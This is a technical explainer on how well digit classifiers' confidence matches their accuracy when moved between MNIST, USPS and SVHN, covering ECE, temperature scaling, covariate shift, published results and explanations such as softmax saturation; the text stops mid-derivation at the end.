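# Confidence calibration under large image domain shifts, from MNIST to SVHN

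## Confidence, calibration error and the three digit datasets

Confidence calibration is the study of whether the probabilities a classifier attaches to its answers match how often those answers are right. If an image classifier gives each of 100 predictions a probability of 80%, about 80 of them should be correct. This matters whenever people act on the probability as well as the answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. A hospital can choose a sensible cut-off for that handover only if predictions made with 95% confidence are wrong about one time in twenty.

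Most calibration methods assume that a classifier will be used on images from the same distribution as those it was calibrated on. A domain shift, which is a change in the kind of image, breaks that assumption. Digit recognition makes the effect easy to study. Researchers can train a network on one collection of digit images, test it on another, and compare its confidence with its accuracy. The ten possible answers stay the same and only the look of the images changes. Most of the measurements come from two studies, *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026). Both use MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

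### From logits to confidence

A neural network for digit recognition ends in ten scores, one per digit, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_0, \dots, z_9$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the ten results add up to 1. The network predicts the digit with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. This calculation gives every image, even one with no digit in it, a predicted digit and a confidence of at least 10%.

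Adding the same constant to all ten logits changes nothing, so only the differences between them matter. Writing $\hat{y}$ for the predicted digit, the confidence is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \hat{y}} e^{-(z_{\hat{y}} - z_j)}}$$

The differences in the exponent are the logit margins, the amounts by which the predicted digit's logit exceeds each of the others. If all nine margins are equal, a margin of 2 gives a confidence of 45%, a margin of 5 gives 94%, and a margin of 10 gives 99.96%.

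### Measuring the mismatch

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The condition concerns only the label the network picks. Dong and colleagues call it top-label calibration, and they also study two versions that cover the remaining labels: class-wise calibration, which applies the same test to each digit's probability separately, and canonical calibration, which applies it to the whole vector of ten probabilities at once. The error figures that allow a comparison with Park and colleagues are the top-label ones.

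Nobody can check the condition directly, because confidence is continuous and a test set has very few images at any exact value. The usual remedy is to sort the images by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width, $B_1$ to $B_M$, and compute the mean confidence and accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. The points for a well-calibrated classifier lie along the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many images each bin holds, so a large dip may come from only a few images.

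Two single-number summaries are in common use. The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy over a whole set of images, positive when the classifier is overconfident. (Guo and colleagues use the same phrase for the difference within one bin.) The expected calibration error, or ECE, takes the difference bin by bin, drops the sign, and weights each bin by its share of the $n$ images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

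Park and colleagues call this quantity the empirical calibration error but use the same formula. Like Guo and colleagues, they use 15 bins, so the top bin runs from 93.3% to 100%.

An invented example with 100 images and three bins shows how the two summaries differ.

| Confidence bin | Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
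| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.135, or 13.5%. Over the whole set, the mean confidence is 0.675 and the accuracy is 0.58, so the calibration gap is 0.095. The gap is smaller than the ECE because the underconfidence in the bottom bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the other two.

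Park and colleagues argue that underestimating uncertainty is often worse than overestimating it, and so they also report a one-sided ECE that counts only the overconfident bins:

$$\text{one-sided ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \max\bigl\{0,\ \text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr\}$$

In the example this sum, $O$, is 0.015 + 0.10 = 0.115, and the matching sum over underconfident bins, $U$, is 0.02. ECE is $O + U$ and the calibration gap is $O - U$, so the two are equal exactly when no bin is underconfident. If only 4 of the 20 images in the bottom bin had been correct, that bin would have been overconfident by 0.10, accuracy would have fallen to 0.54, and $O$, ECE and the calibration gap would all have been 0.135.

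The same algebra gives the gap as $2O$ minus ECE, so Park and colleagues' two numbers together give its sign and size, which ECE alone does not. None of these measures shows whether a classifier is useful. As Park and colleagues point out, a classifier that always gave each label's base rate, whatever the image, would be well calibrated.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to repair miscalibration is to leave the network alone and rescale its logits. Temperature scaling divides all of them by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

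$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j / T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the margins and lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. In the earlier illustration, $T = 2.5$ reduces a lead of 5 to a lead of 2 and cuts the confidence from 94% to 45%. The confidence of a ten-digit classifier approaches 10% as $T$ goes to infinity and 100% as $T$ goes to zero. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order, so the predicted digit and the accuracy stay the same, and the method can close a calibration gap only by changing the confidence.

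Guo and colleagues choose $T$ by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled images held out from training. The negative log-likelihood is minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the true labels. This is a convex problem with one parameter, which a computer solves in a fraction of a second. They assume that the held-out and test images come from the same distribution, and under that assumption temperature scaling was often the best of the methods they compared.

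Park and colleagues use the same method but multiply the logits instead of dividing them, so their parameter corresponds to $1/T$, and a multiplier of 0.4 is a temperature of 2.5. They also fit it differently, by minimising the squared distance between the vector of probabilities and a vector with 1 at the true label and 0 elsewhere. The loss for a confident mistake is at most 2 under squared error but has no upper limit under log-likelihood, so the two criteria can give different temperatures for the same network and images.

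### Source, target and what may change between them

The source domain is the collection of images a classifier is trained on, and the target domain is the different collection it is then used on. A calibrator is source-fitted if its parameters are fitted to labelled source images and target-fitted if they are fitted to labelled target images. Target-fitted calibrators are often unavailable because labels for the target images may not exist.

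Work on calibration across domains usually assumes covariate shift. Writing $P_s$ and $P_t$ for probabilities in the source and the target, $X$ for the image and $Y$ for the label, the assumption is

$$P_s(X) \neq P_t(X), \qquad P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X)$$

The mix of images changes, but any particular image has the same label probabilities in both domains. This seems safe for digits, since a picture of a 7 is a 7 in either collection. But the second equation is weaker than it appears, because Park and colleagues require it only for images that can occur in both domains. If an image occurs only in the target, the source has no labels for the equation to transfer.

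Methods that reuse source labels therefore also need support overlap, which means that every kind of target image must occur in the source, though the source may contain other kinds too. The importance weight $w(x) = P_t(x)/P_s(x)$ measures how much more likely an image is in the target than in the source, and it can become very large as overlap weakens. If the source is 90% scanned digits and 10% photographs, and the target is half and half, each source photograph has a weight of 5 and has to stand in for many target photographs. With 1% photographs in the source the weight rises to 50, and with none there are no source photographs to weight. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, warn that the ratio can grow to infinity when the source fails to cover the target. Park and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming a fixed upper bound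 on the weight.

### The three datasets

| | MNIST | USPS | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits from envelopes | Photographed house numbers |
| Original format | 28 × 28, grey | 16 × 16, grey | 32 × 32, colour |
| Training images | 60,000 | 7,291 | 73,257 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 2,007 | 26,032 |
| Held out for calibration by Park and colleagues | 10,000 | 1,093 | 10,988 |

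MNIST is the cleanest of the three. *THE MNIST DATABASE of handwritten digits* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) explains that the digits were written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students, and that the original scans were pure black and white. The compilers shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, which introduced grey levels, and centred it in a 28 by 28 pixel field. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, already misclassified fewer than 1% of the test images.

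The USPS digits come from envelopes that the U.S. Postal Service scanned automatically. According to a description of the data at Florida State University, the original scans varied in size and orientation, and processing then straightened and standardised them. The test set is considered difficult, and an error rate of 2.5% excellent. The training set is unbalanced, with 1,194 zeros and 542 eights. *Contrastive Domain Adaptation* (Thota and Leontidis, 2021) describes the shift between MNIST and USPS as relatively small, since both contain greyscale handwriting, and the shift between MNIST and SVHN as drastic.

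SVHN stands for Street View House Numbers. Netzer, Wang and colleagues, in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, used an automatic detector and paid annotators to cut the digits out of Google Street View photographs. They also released 531,131 additional, easier images for training. Most of the digits are printed and were meant to be easy to read, but fonts, colours and lighting vary widely, and many of the pictures are blurred or distorted. In the original photographs the digits ranged from 9 to 403 pixels in height. Netzer and colleagues widened the crop around tall, narrow digits to make it square without stretching them. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, this leaves distracting digits beside the labelled one. An image with the label 5 may show a 5 with half of a 1 and half of an 8 beside it, which training on MNIST does not prepare a model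 for.

SVHN is not especially hard for a network trained on it. Netzer and colleagues put human accuracy at 98.0%, and Guo and colleagues trained a 152-layer network on SVHN that erred on 1.98% of the test images, with an ECE of 0.44% before any calibration. So when a network trained on another domain has a large calibration error on SVHN, the error is due more to the domain shift than to the difficulty of the images.

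An MNIST classifier expects a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, so Park and colleagues shrink the SVHN images to that size and convert them to grey. They enlarge the USPS images to the same size. SVHN loses some information in the conversion, but probably not enough to make the digits unreadable, since the best system of Netzer and colleagues reached 90.6% on grey versions of the images at the full 32 by 32. The converted images still look unlike MNIST because they keep the shadows, textured backgrounds and neighbouring digits of the original photographs. Netzer and colleagues found that even software for reducing such images to pure black and white typically failed to separate the digit from its background.

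Dong and colleagues instead keep SVHN in colour and give every image three channels at 28 by 28 pixels, which for a grey MNIST digit would ordinarily mean repeating the same values three times. Park and colleagues train on one collection and test on another, whereas Dong and colleagues take one collection as the target and merge the other two into the source. Their SVHN classifier is therefore trained on MNIST and USPS, and their MNIST classifier on USPS and the street photographs in SVHN.

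## How the uncalibrated gap grows from one digit dataset to another

Park and colleagues first tested their classifiers without correcting the probabilities. The MNIST classifier misclassified 0.89% of the MNIST test images and 70.41% of the SVHN ones, and its ECE rose from 0.83% to 59.96%. The table lists all five of their digit dataset combinations in order of error. The mean confidence in the last column is calculated from the other figures.

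| Trained on | Tested on | Error | ECE | One-sided ECE | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 0.89% | 0.83% | 0.82% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | USPS | 22.52% | 21.26% | 21.26% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 34.14% | 33.94% | 33.94% | 99.8% |
| USPS | MNIST | 47.44% | 42.43% | 42.43% | 95.0% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 70.41% | 59.96% | 59.96% | 89.6% |

### Accuracy falls and confidence barely moves

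Mean confidence is accuracy plus the calibration gap, so the published figures are enough to recover it. With $O$ for the one-sided ECE, as before:

$$\text{mean confidence} = \text{accuracy} + 2O - \text{ECE}$$

For the MNIST classifier on MNIST, this gives a confidence of 99.11% + 1.64% − 0.83% = 99.92%. On SVHN, it gives 29.59% + 119.92% − 59.96% = 89.55%. From MNIST to SVHN, accuracy fell by about 70 points and confidence by about 10. On USPS, accuracy was 22 points lower than on MNIST, but confidence was only 1 point lower.

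Writing the gap in terms of the error rate explains why the ECE and error columns look so alike:

$$\text{gap} = \text{error} - (1 - \text{mean confidence})$$

The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is largest when every answer has a confidence of 100%, and it then equals the error rate. Each point that mean confidence falls below 100% reduces the gap by one point. In the four rows with a shift, ECE and one-sided ECE agree to two decimal places, so underconfident bins contribute almost nothing and the ECE is effectively the gap. For the MNIST classifier on SVHN, mean confidence is 10 points below 100%, and the ECE is 85% of the error rate. In the other three shifted rows, the ECE is between 89% and 99% of the error rate.

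The proportion is just as high without any shift, since 0.83% is 93% of 0.89%. The MNIST classifier was already close to certain about nearly every prediction, including the wrong ones, but it made so few mistakes on MNIST that its average overconfidence could not exceed 0.89 percentage points. A low ECE on source images is weak evidence that a classifier's confidence will drop when it starts to fail, because a classifier that is right 99% of the time can have a low ECE even if it is certain every time.

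### Expected and actual mistakes

If a classifier's probabilities were right, its number of mistakes on a test set would be roughly the number of images multiplied by the difference between 100% and its mean confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test images | Mistakes expected from confidence | Actual mistakes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 10,000 | 8 | 89 | about 11 |
| MNIST | USPS | 2,007 | 25 | 452 | about 18 |
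| SVHN | MNIST | 10,000 | 20 | 3,414 | about 170 |
| USPS | MNIST | 10,000 | 501 | 4,744 | about 9 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 26,032 | 2,720 | 18,329 | about 7 |

The rows rank very differently by ratio than by gap. The MNIST classifier on SVHN has the largest gap but the smallest ratio, because its confidence fell to 90%. The SVHN classifier on MNIST has a much smaller gap, but it made about 170 times as many mistakes as its probabilities implied. The ratios in the first and third rows are approximate because the published figures have two decimals. The gap is the better guide to how far average confidence is from average accuracy, while the ratio matters more to someone who accepts answers up to a chosen risk of error.

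These averages also limit how many answers can have had low confidence. The SVHN classifier's confidence on MNIST falls short of 100% by an average of 0.2 points. If more than 4% of the images had received a confidence of 95% or less, those images alone would have raised the average shortfall above 0.2 points. So at least 96% of the images received a confidence above 95%. Since 34% of all the answers were wrong, at least 30% of the images received a wrong digit with confidence above 95%. A rule that referred answers with a confidence of 95% or less to a person would have missed all of these errors.

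The same reasoning gives a looser limit for the MNIST classifier on SVHN. The classifier can have given a confidence of 50% or less to at most 21% of the images, so it gave a wrong digit with a confidence above 50% to at least 49% of all the images. Beyond that, the mean confidence of 89.6% doesn't determine how the confidences were spread. It could come from a confidence of about 90% on every image, or from a confidence near 100% on most images and much lower confidence on the rest.

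### What the size of a shift means

The gap depends on the direction of the shift, so it can't be explained only by a distance between the two collections of images, which would be the same both ways. The gap is 60.0 points from MNIST to SVHN but 33.9 from SVHN to MNIST. It is 21.3 points from MNIST to USPS and about twice as large, 42.4 points, from USPS to MNIST.

Visual similarity doesn't predict the order either. USPS and MNIST both contain grey handwriting, and Park and colleagues call the shift from USPS to MNIST small. Yet the USPS classifier made more mistakes on MNIST and had a larger gap than the SVHN classifier, which was trained on street photographs. Both were tested on the same 10,000 images, which the MNIST classifier classified almost perfectly. The difficulty therefore depends on what a classifier learned from its source dataset, not on the test images alone.

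In both pairs, the gap is smaller when the more varied dataset is the source. A plain dark-and-light digit is not far outside the range of SVHN, but nothing in MNIST resembles a street photograph. The support of the more varied dataset covers more of the other's support than the reverse. Park and colleagues likewise describe going from USPS to MNIST as a shift to a similar but more varied dataset. But two pairs are too few to separate the effect of variety from the effects of other differences between the sources. USPS has about a tenth as many training images as SVHN, and the number of examples may matter as much as their variety.

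Another option is to define the size of a shift by its effect. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble* (2023), a paper on recalibrating classifiers for unfamiliar test sets, equates a test set's difficulty, meaning how far it lies outside a given classifier's experience, with the classifier's accuracy on it. By this definition, MNIST to SVHN and SVHN to MNIST are different shifts, and the gaps in the digit results grow in order of shift size. That agreement is nearly guaranteed, because the gap has to follow the error rate when mean confidence stays between 90% and 100%. The definition is also of little use for predicting the gap, because measuring accuracy on the target requires target labels, and anyone with those labels can measure the gap directly.

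The size of an artificial distortion, such as a rotation angle, is easy to measure and doesn't depend on the classifier. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues rotated MNIST test digits through growing angles, among other distortions, and found that the quality of the predicted probabilities worsened along with accuracy. Rotation has a limit, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9 and the original label no longer fits the image. The shift from handwriting to street photographs has no such scale, because the stroke, the background, the lighting and the neighbouring digits all change together.

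### Two collections as the source

Dong and colleagues made a second set of measurements six years later, with different networks. They trained on merged datasets, which are broader than the single datasets that Park and colleagues used. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ECE over ten runs for two networks that they trained in the ordinary way and did not calibrate. LeNet-5 is a small network from the 1990s, and DenseNet40 is a 40-layer network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones.

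| Source | Target | LeNet-5 | DenseNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS and SVHN | MNIST | 27.3 ± 2.6% | 23.4 ± 1.8% |
| MNIST and SVHN | USPS | 22.9 ± 1.5% | 15.7 ± 0.8% |
| MNIST and USPS | SVHN | 61.9 ± 6.2% | 80.8 ± 6.3% |

A third network, the 20-layer ResNet20, had an ECE of 9.1% on USPS and 68.2% on SVHN. SVHN is by far the hardest target for every network, and the two studies found similar ECEs on it. LeNet-5 had 61.9% after training on MNIST and USPS, and the classifier that Park and colleagues trained on MNIST alone had 59.96%. Adding USPS apparently did little to prepare the network for photographs. USPS is all handwriting, and with the standard training sets it would make up only about 11% of a merged MNIST and USPS source.

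For the other two targets, USPS and MNIST, the source data include SVHN, but calibration is still poor. LeNet-5 had an ECE of 22.9% on USPS, slightly above the 21.26% that Park and colleagues found with MNIST as the only source. On MNIST, its ECE was 27.3%, below both of their single-source figures, 33.94% from SVHN and 42.43% from USPS. Combining sources may have helped on MNIST, but the studies also used different networks and image formats, so the comparison can't show that it did.

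Which network is best calibrated depends on the target. DenseNet40 has a lower ECE than LeNet-5 on MNIST and USPS, but on SVHN its ECE is 19 points higher, a difference of about three standard deviations. DenseNet40's advantage on the easier targets may come partly from higher accuracy, because ECE closely follows the error rate when confidence is high.

If no bin was underconfident on SVHN, as in the shifted digit results of Park and colleagues, the ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. Because mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, accuracy can be at most 100% minus the ECE. That limit is 19.2% for DenseNet40, 31.8% for ResNet20 and 38.1% for LeNet-5. Random guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time. If DenseNet40 did at least that well, its mean confidence was at least 90.8%.

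The standard deviations also help interpret the earlier results. Park and colleagues give no spread for their uncalibrated figures, which come from the single best network trained on each source. If retraining would have changed those figures about as much as it changed LeNet-5's, by 2 or 3 points on the handwritten targets and 6 on SVHN, then the 26-point difference between the two directions of MNIST and SVHN is too large to be explained by variation between training runs. The 8.5-point difference between USPS and SVHN as sources for MNIST is probably real too, but less certain.

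### Other images and newer networks

The near equality of ECE and error is partly a feature of the digit experiments. Park and colleagues ran the same test on Office-31, which contains images of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon, a DSLR camera and a webcam. Mean confidence can again be calculated from the error and the two calibration errors.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error | ECE | Mean confidence | ECE as a share of error |
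|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Webcam | 61.67% | 43.82% | 82% | 71% |
| DSLR | Amazon | 70.05% | 35.09% | 65% | 50% |
| Webcam | Amazon | 58.02% | 27.48% | 69% | 47% |

The classifier trained on DSLR images failed on the Amazon images almost as often as the MNIST classifier failed on SVHN, about 70% of the time. Its ECE was 25 points lower because its mean confidence was 65% instead of 90%. The error rate therefore limits how large the gap can be but doesn't determine its size. Confidence can fall further with 31 possible answers than with ten, since the lowest possible confidence is about 3% instead of 10%. The DSLR training set is also small, at 348 images. The results include no Office-31 test on images from the source domain, so it is unclear how much of the lower confidence is a response to the shift. These classifiers may have been less confident even on source images. The test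 sets are small as well. With 120 webcam images, the 61.67% error rate has a standard error of more than 4 points.

Networks trained on far more images are a larger exception. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while the Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (ECE of 3.8%).

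Hekler and colleagues then distorted the images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell for all the networks. The ECE of the older networks rose with each level, as earlier studies had found, but that of the newer ones fell. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs gathered by ImageNet's original procedure, ECE also fell for the newer networks, by 2.2 to 3.7 points, and rose for the older ones, by 1.6 to 5.1.

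Under the shift, confidence rose relative to accuracy in both the newer and older networks, as it does between digit datasets. The newer networks differed in that they started out underconfident and their gap rose less. An underconfident network has a negative gap, so a small rise brings the gap closer to zero and lowers the ECE. Starting out underconfident would have helped little on SVHN. If every bin of ConvNeXt was underconfident on ordinary images, its gap started at −9.4 points. The MNIST classifier's gap rose by 59 points between MNIST and SVHN, and starting 9.4 points lower would have offset less than a sixth of that rise.

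The exception disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks, continuing their training on smaller, specialised collections of medical images. When they applied 15 kinds of distortion to one of these collections, about 10,000 images of skin lesions, ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Since the designs had not changed, Hekler and colleagues attribute the earlier robustness to training, particularly to pretraining on vast numbers of similar images. Pretraining on a large collection can't be the whole explanation, because their Vision Transformer was also pretrained on one, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, and still behaved like the older networks. They did not vary the design, the pretraining data and the training procedure separately, so their experiments don't show which of these made the newer networks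 underconfident in the first place. Like the fine-tuned networks, the digit classifiers learned their final task from a narrow collection of images.

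## Why confidence falls less than accuracy

A prediction is correct if the true digit has the largest logit, even by a small margin. Confidence depends on the size of the margin, whether or not the predicted digit is correct. A shift in the images can therefore make most predictions wrong and still leave large margins. Training makes this more likely because it gives a digit classifier much larger margins than correct predictions require.

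### How training saturates the softmax

Suppose that the predicted digit leads each of the other nine by the same margin $m$. Its confidence is then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-m}}$$

If the prediction is correct, the training loss on that image, the negative log-likelihood, is $\log(1 + 9e^{-m})$. The loss shrinks as the margin $m$ grows but never reaches zero. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can therefore lower its loss by multiplying all its logits by a number above 1, which widens every margin without changing any prediction. Because no finite logits minimize the loss, training keeps widening the margins until something else stops it, such as a limit on the number of passes through the data or a penalty on large weights. Misclassified training images would also slow the growth, because larger logits increase the loss on a mistake, but MNIST has few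 images that a modern network can't learn to classify.

Confidence hardly changes with the margin once the margin is large. The slope of the confidence curve is $\hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})$, so confidence changes at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit of margin when it is at 50%, but only 0.04 points per unit at a margin of 10. The softmax is then saturated, and a network can lose much of its margin before its confidence falls noticeably.

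| Margin on source images | Confidence | After losing half the margin | After losing three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.8% | 69.1% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 94.3% | 57.5% |
| 15 | 99.9997% | 99.5% | 82.5% |
| 20 | 99.999998% | 99.96% | 94.3% |

Networks with any of these margins would have confidence close to 100% on source images. If the margin then halved, confidence would drop to 69% for the first network but stay above 99.9% for the last. Mean confidence on source images is therefore a poor guide to how far confidence will fall on images from another domain.

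The same formula gives rough margins for the MNIST classifier that Park and colleagues trained. Its mean confidence of 99.92% on MNIST corresponds to a margin of 9.3, and its 89.55% on SVHN to a margin of 4.3. The margin more than halved, while confidence fell by only 10 percentage points. For confidence to fall to 29.6%, as accuracy did, the margin would have had to shrink by 86%, to 1.3. These margins are only illustrative, because real margins differ between digits and between images, and the margin that matches an average confidence is not the average margin.

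### Arbitrarily high confidence far from the data

Saturation explains why confidence can stay high despite a large loss of margin, but not how unfamiliar images affect the margins. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that margins can grow without limit in a large class of networks.

The class consists of networks built from linear operations, such as convolutions, and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. As long as no ReLU switches between these two cases, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The switching points therefore divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own weights and constant.

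Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a number $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ increases, the input moves outwards in a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't return to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. In that region the logit of digit $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where the weights $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The margin of digit $k$ over digit $j$ is

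$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

If no two digits have identical weights in the region, one digit has the largest $v \cdot x$ for almost every image. As $\alpha$ grows, that digit's margin over every other digit grows in proportion and its confidence approaches 100%, whether or not the input looks like that digit. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature can't prevent this, because a larger $\alpha$ cancels out the division. Hein and colleagues also prove that this doesn't happen in radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, these networks give all labels nearly equal probability.

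Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. To test how much protection this gives, they scaled up each of a set of random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN. After they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% of the images with the MNIST network and 99.9% with the SVHN network.

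Valid images without any digit can therefore produce very high confidence. But Hein and colleagues made these images by increasing the contrast until the network was nearly certain, whereas nobody selected the SVHN photographs for high confidence. The theorem shows that nothing in a ReLU network forces confidence down on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't predict how confident a network will be on a particular set of photographs.

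### Features that shrink on unfamiliar images

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found the opposite tendency in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction a network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, that best prediction gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training set, which is about 10% for every digit in MNIST.

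In their explanation, each layer multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the matrices respond mainly to the few directions that the features of training images follow. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly in other directions, so the multiplication produces smaller numbers. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases.

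Kang and colleagues checked these steps in a four-layer network trained on MNIST and tested on rotated digits, and in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and tested on noisy images. As the rotation or noise increased, the features in the later layers became smaller, and a smaller share of them lay in the directions to which the weights respond. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, so that only the biases contributed, the output was close to the label frequencies. Across eight datasets of images and text, the more easily a simple classifier could tell the test data from the training data, the closer the predictions were to the constant.

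Their theory connects the shrinking to the large margins that saturate the softmax. For a simplified type of ReLU network with two labels, they show that fitting the training data with a large margin requires large features on training inputs. They also show that, in a deep network, training leaves only a narrow set of directions along which an input can produce a large output. They hypothesize that real unfamiliar inputs mostly miss these directions, which their measurements support but the theorem does not prove.

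Some unfamiliar images enlarge the features instead. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to fool a classifier, the features grew and the predictions moved further from the constant. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring shrank the features but speckled noise enlarged them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar image can thus produce large features if it contains what the network responds to. This may matter for SVHN, where shadows and neighbouring digits create many edges that resemble pen strokes.

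### Which tendency fits a confidence of 90%

Mean confidence fell when Park and colleagues moved their classifier from MNIST to SVHN, so unlimited growth of the margins does not describe the average image well. Confidence moved in the direction Kang and colleagues describe, but at 89.6% it was still far above the 10% at which the drift would end.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, offer a way to reconcile a strong shrinking of the features with such a high confidence. They write the logit of digit $k$ as

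$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $h$ is the vector of features in the last layer, $w_k$ holds the weights for digit $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. The length of $h$ multiplies all ten logits, so it has the same effect as the inverse of a temperature. If the angles stay the same and the features shrink to half their length, all margins halve. Starting from the rough margin of 9.3 on MNIST, that would leave a margin of 4.7 and a confidence of 92%. The features could therefore have shrunk by about half, just as Kang and colleagues would expect, and confidence would still be about where Park and colleagues found it.

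Shrinking is probably only part of the explanation. Pearce and colleagues examined why softmax confidence fails to identify images from unfamiliar datasets and found that overlap contributed more than extrapolation. Some unfamiliar images had last-layer features like those of training images, and a softmax can't separate images whose features are the same. Softmax confidence also falls only near a boundary between two labels, so an image whose features lie far from those of all the training images, but well inside one digit's region, still receives a high confidence.

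An experiment by Hein and colleagues also suggests that resemblance matters. They trained one MNIST network in the ordinary way and another with added noise images, penalising any confident prediction on the noise. They altered each noise image slightly to make it as hard as possible for the network. The table gives mean confidence on different kinds of greyscale image.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
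|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 82.1% | 75.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 65.4% | 23.9% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10, in grey) | 49.2% | 10.1% |
| Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% |

With ordinary training, confidence was lower on images that looked less like digits, which agrees with a drift towards the constant. Training on noise reduced confidence on photographs to almost exactly 10%, but confidence on handwritten characters fell only from 82% to 75%. Those characters are made of the same kinds of stroke as digits, and a network can't ignore the strokes and still read digits. The SVHN images are photographs too, but they contain digits, and Park and colleagues' classifier was more confident on them than this network was on EMNIST. The two networks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would measure the last-layer features of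 an MNIST classifier on SVHN.

MNIST classifiers also do not all have a mean confidence near 90% on SVHN. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) reports that a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST classified 25.5% of the SVHN images correctly, slightly fewer than the classifier of Park and colleagues. Only 7.0% of the images received a confidence above 90%, and only 10.1% a confidence above 70%, so the mean confidence was below 73%. The features may have shrunk much further in this network, or its margins may have been smaller from the start.

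The results on USPS suggest that the LeNet-5 had smaller margins. It was right on 64.1% of the USPS images with a mean confidence of at most 81%, compared with 98.7% for the classifier of Park and colleagues, so it was less confident even on handwriting. The network design doesn't explain the difference, since Dong and colleagues also used a LeNet-5 and measured an ECE of 61.9% on SVHN, though they trained it on USPS as well as MNIST. Training time and the strength of the penalty on large weights can both affect the margins, so two networks with similar accuracy on SVHN can differ greatly in confidence.

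### Calibration error is at least the gap between the means

The size of the drop in confidence sets a lower limit on the calibration error. Write $r(p)$ for the accuracy among images with confidence $p$. The exact calibration error, without bins, is the average distance between $r(\hat{P})$ and $\hat{P}$. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so

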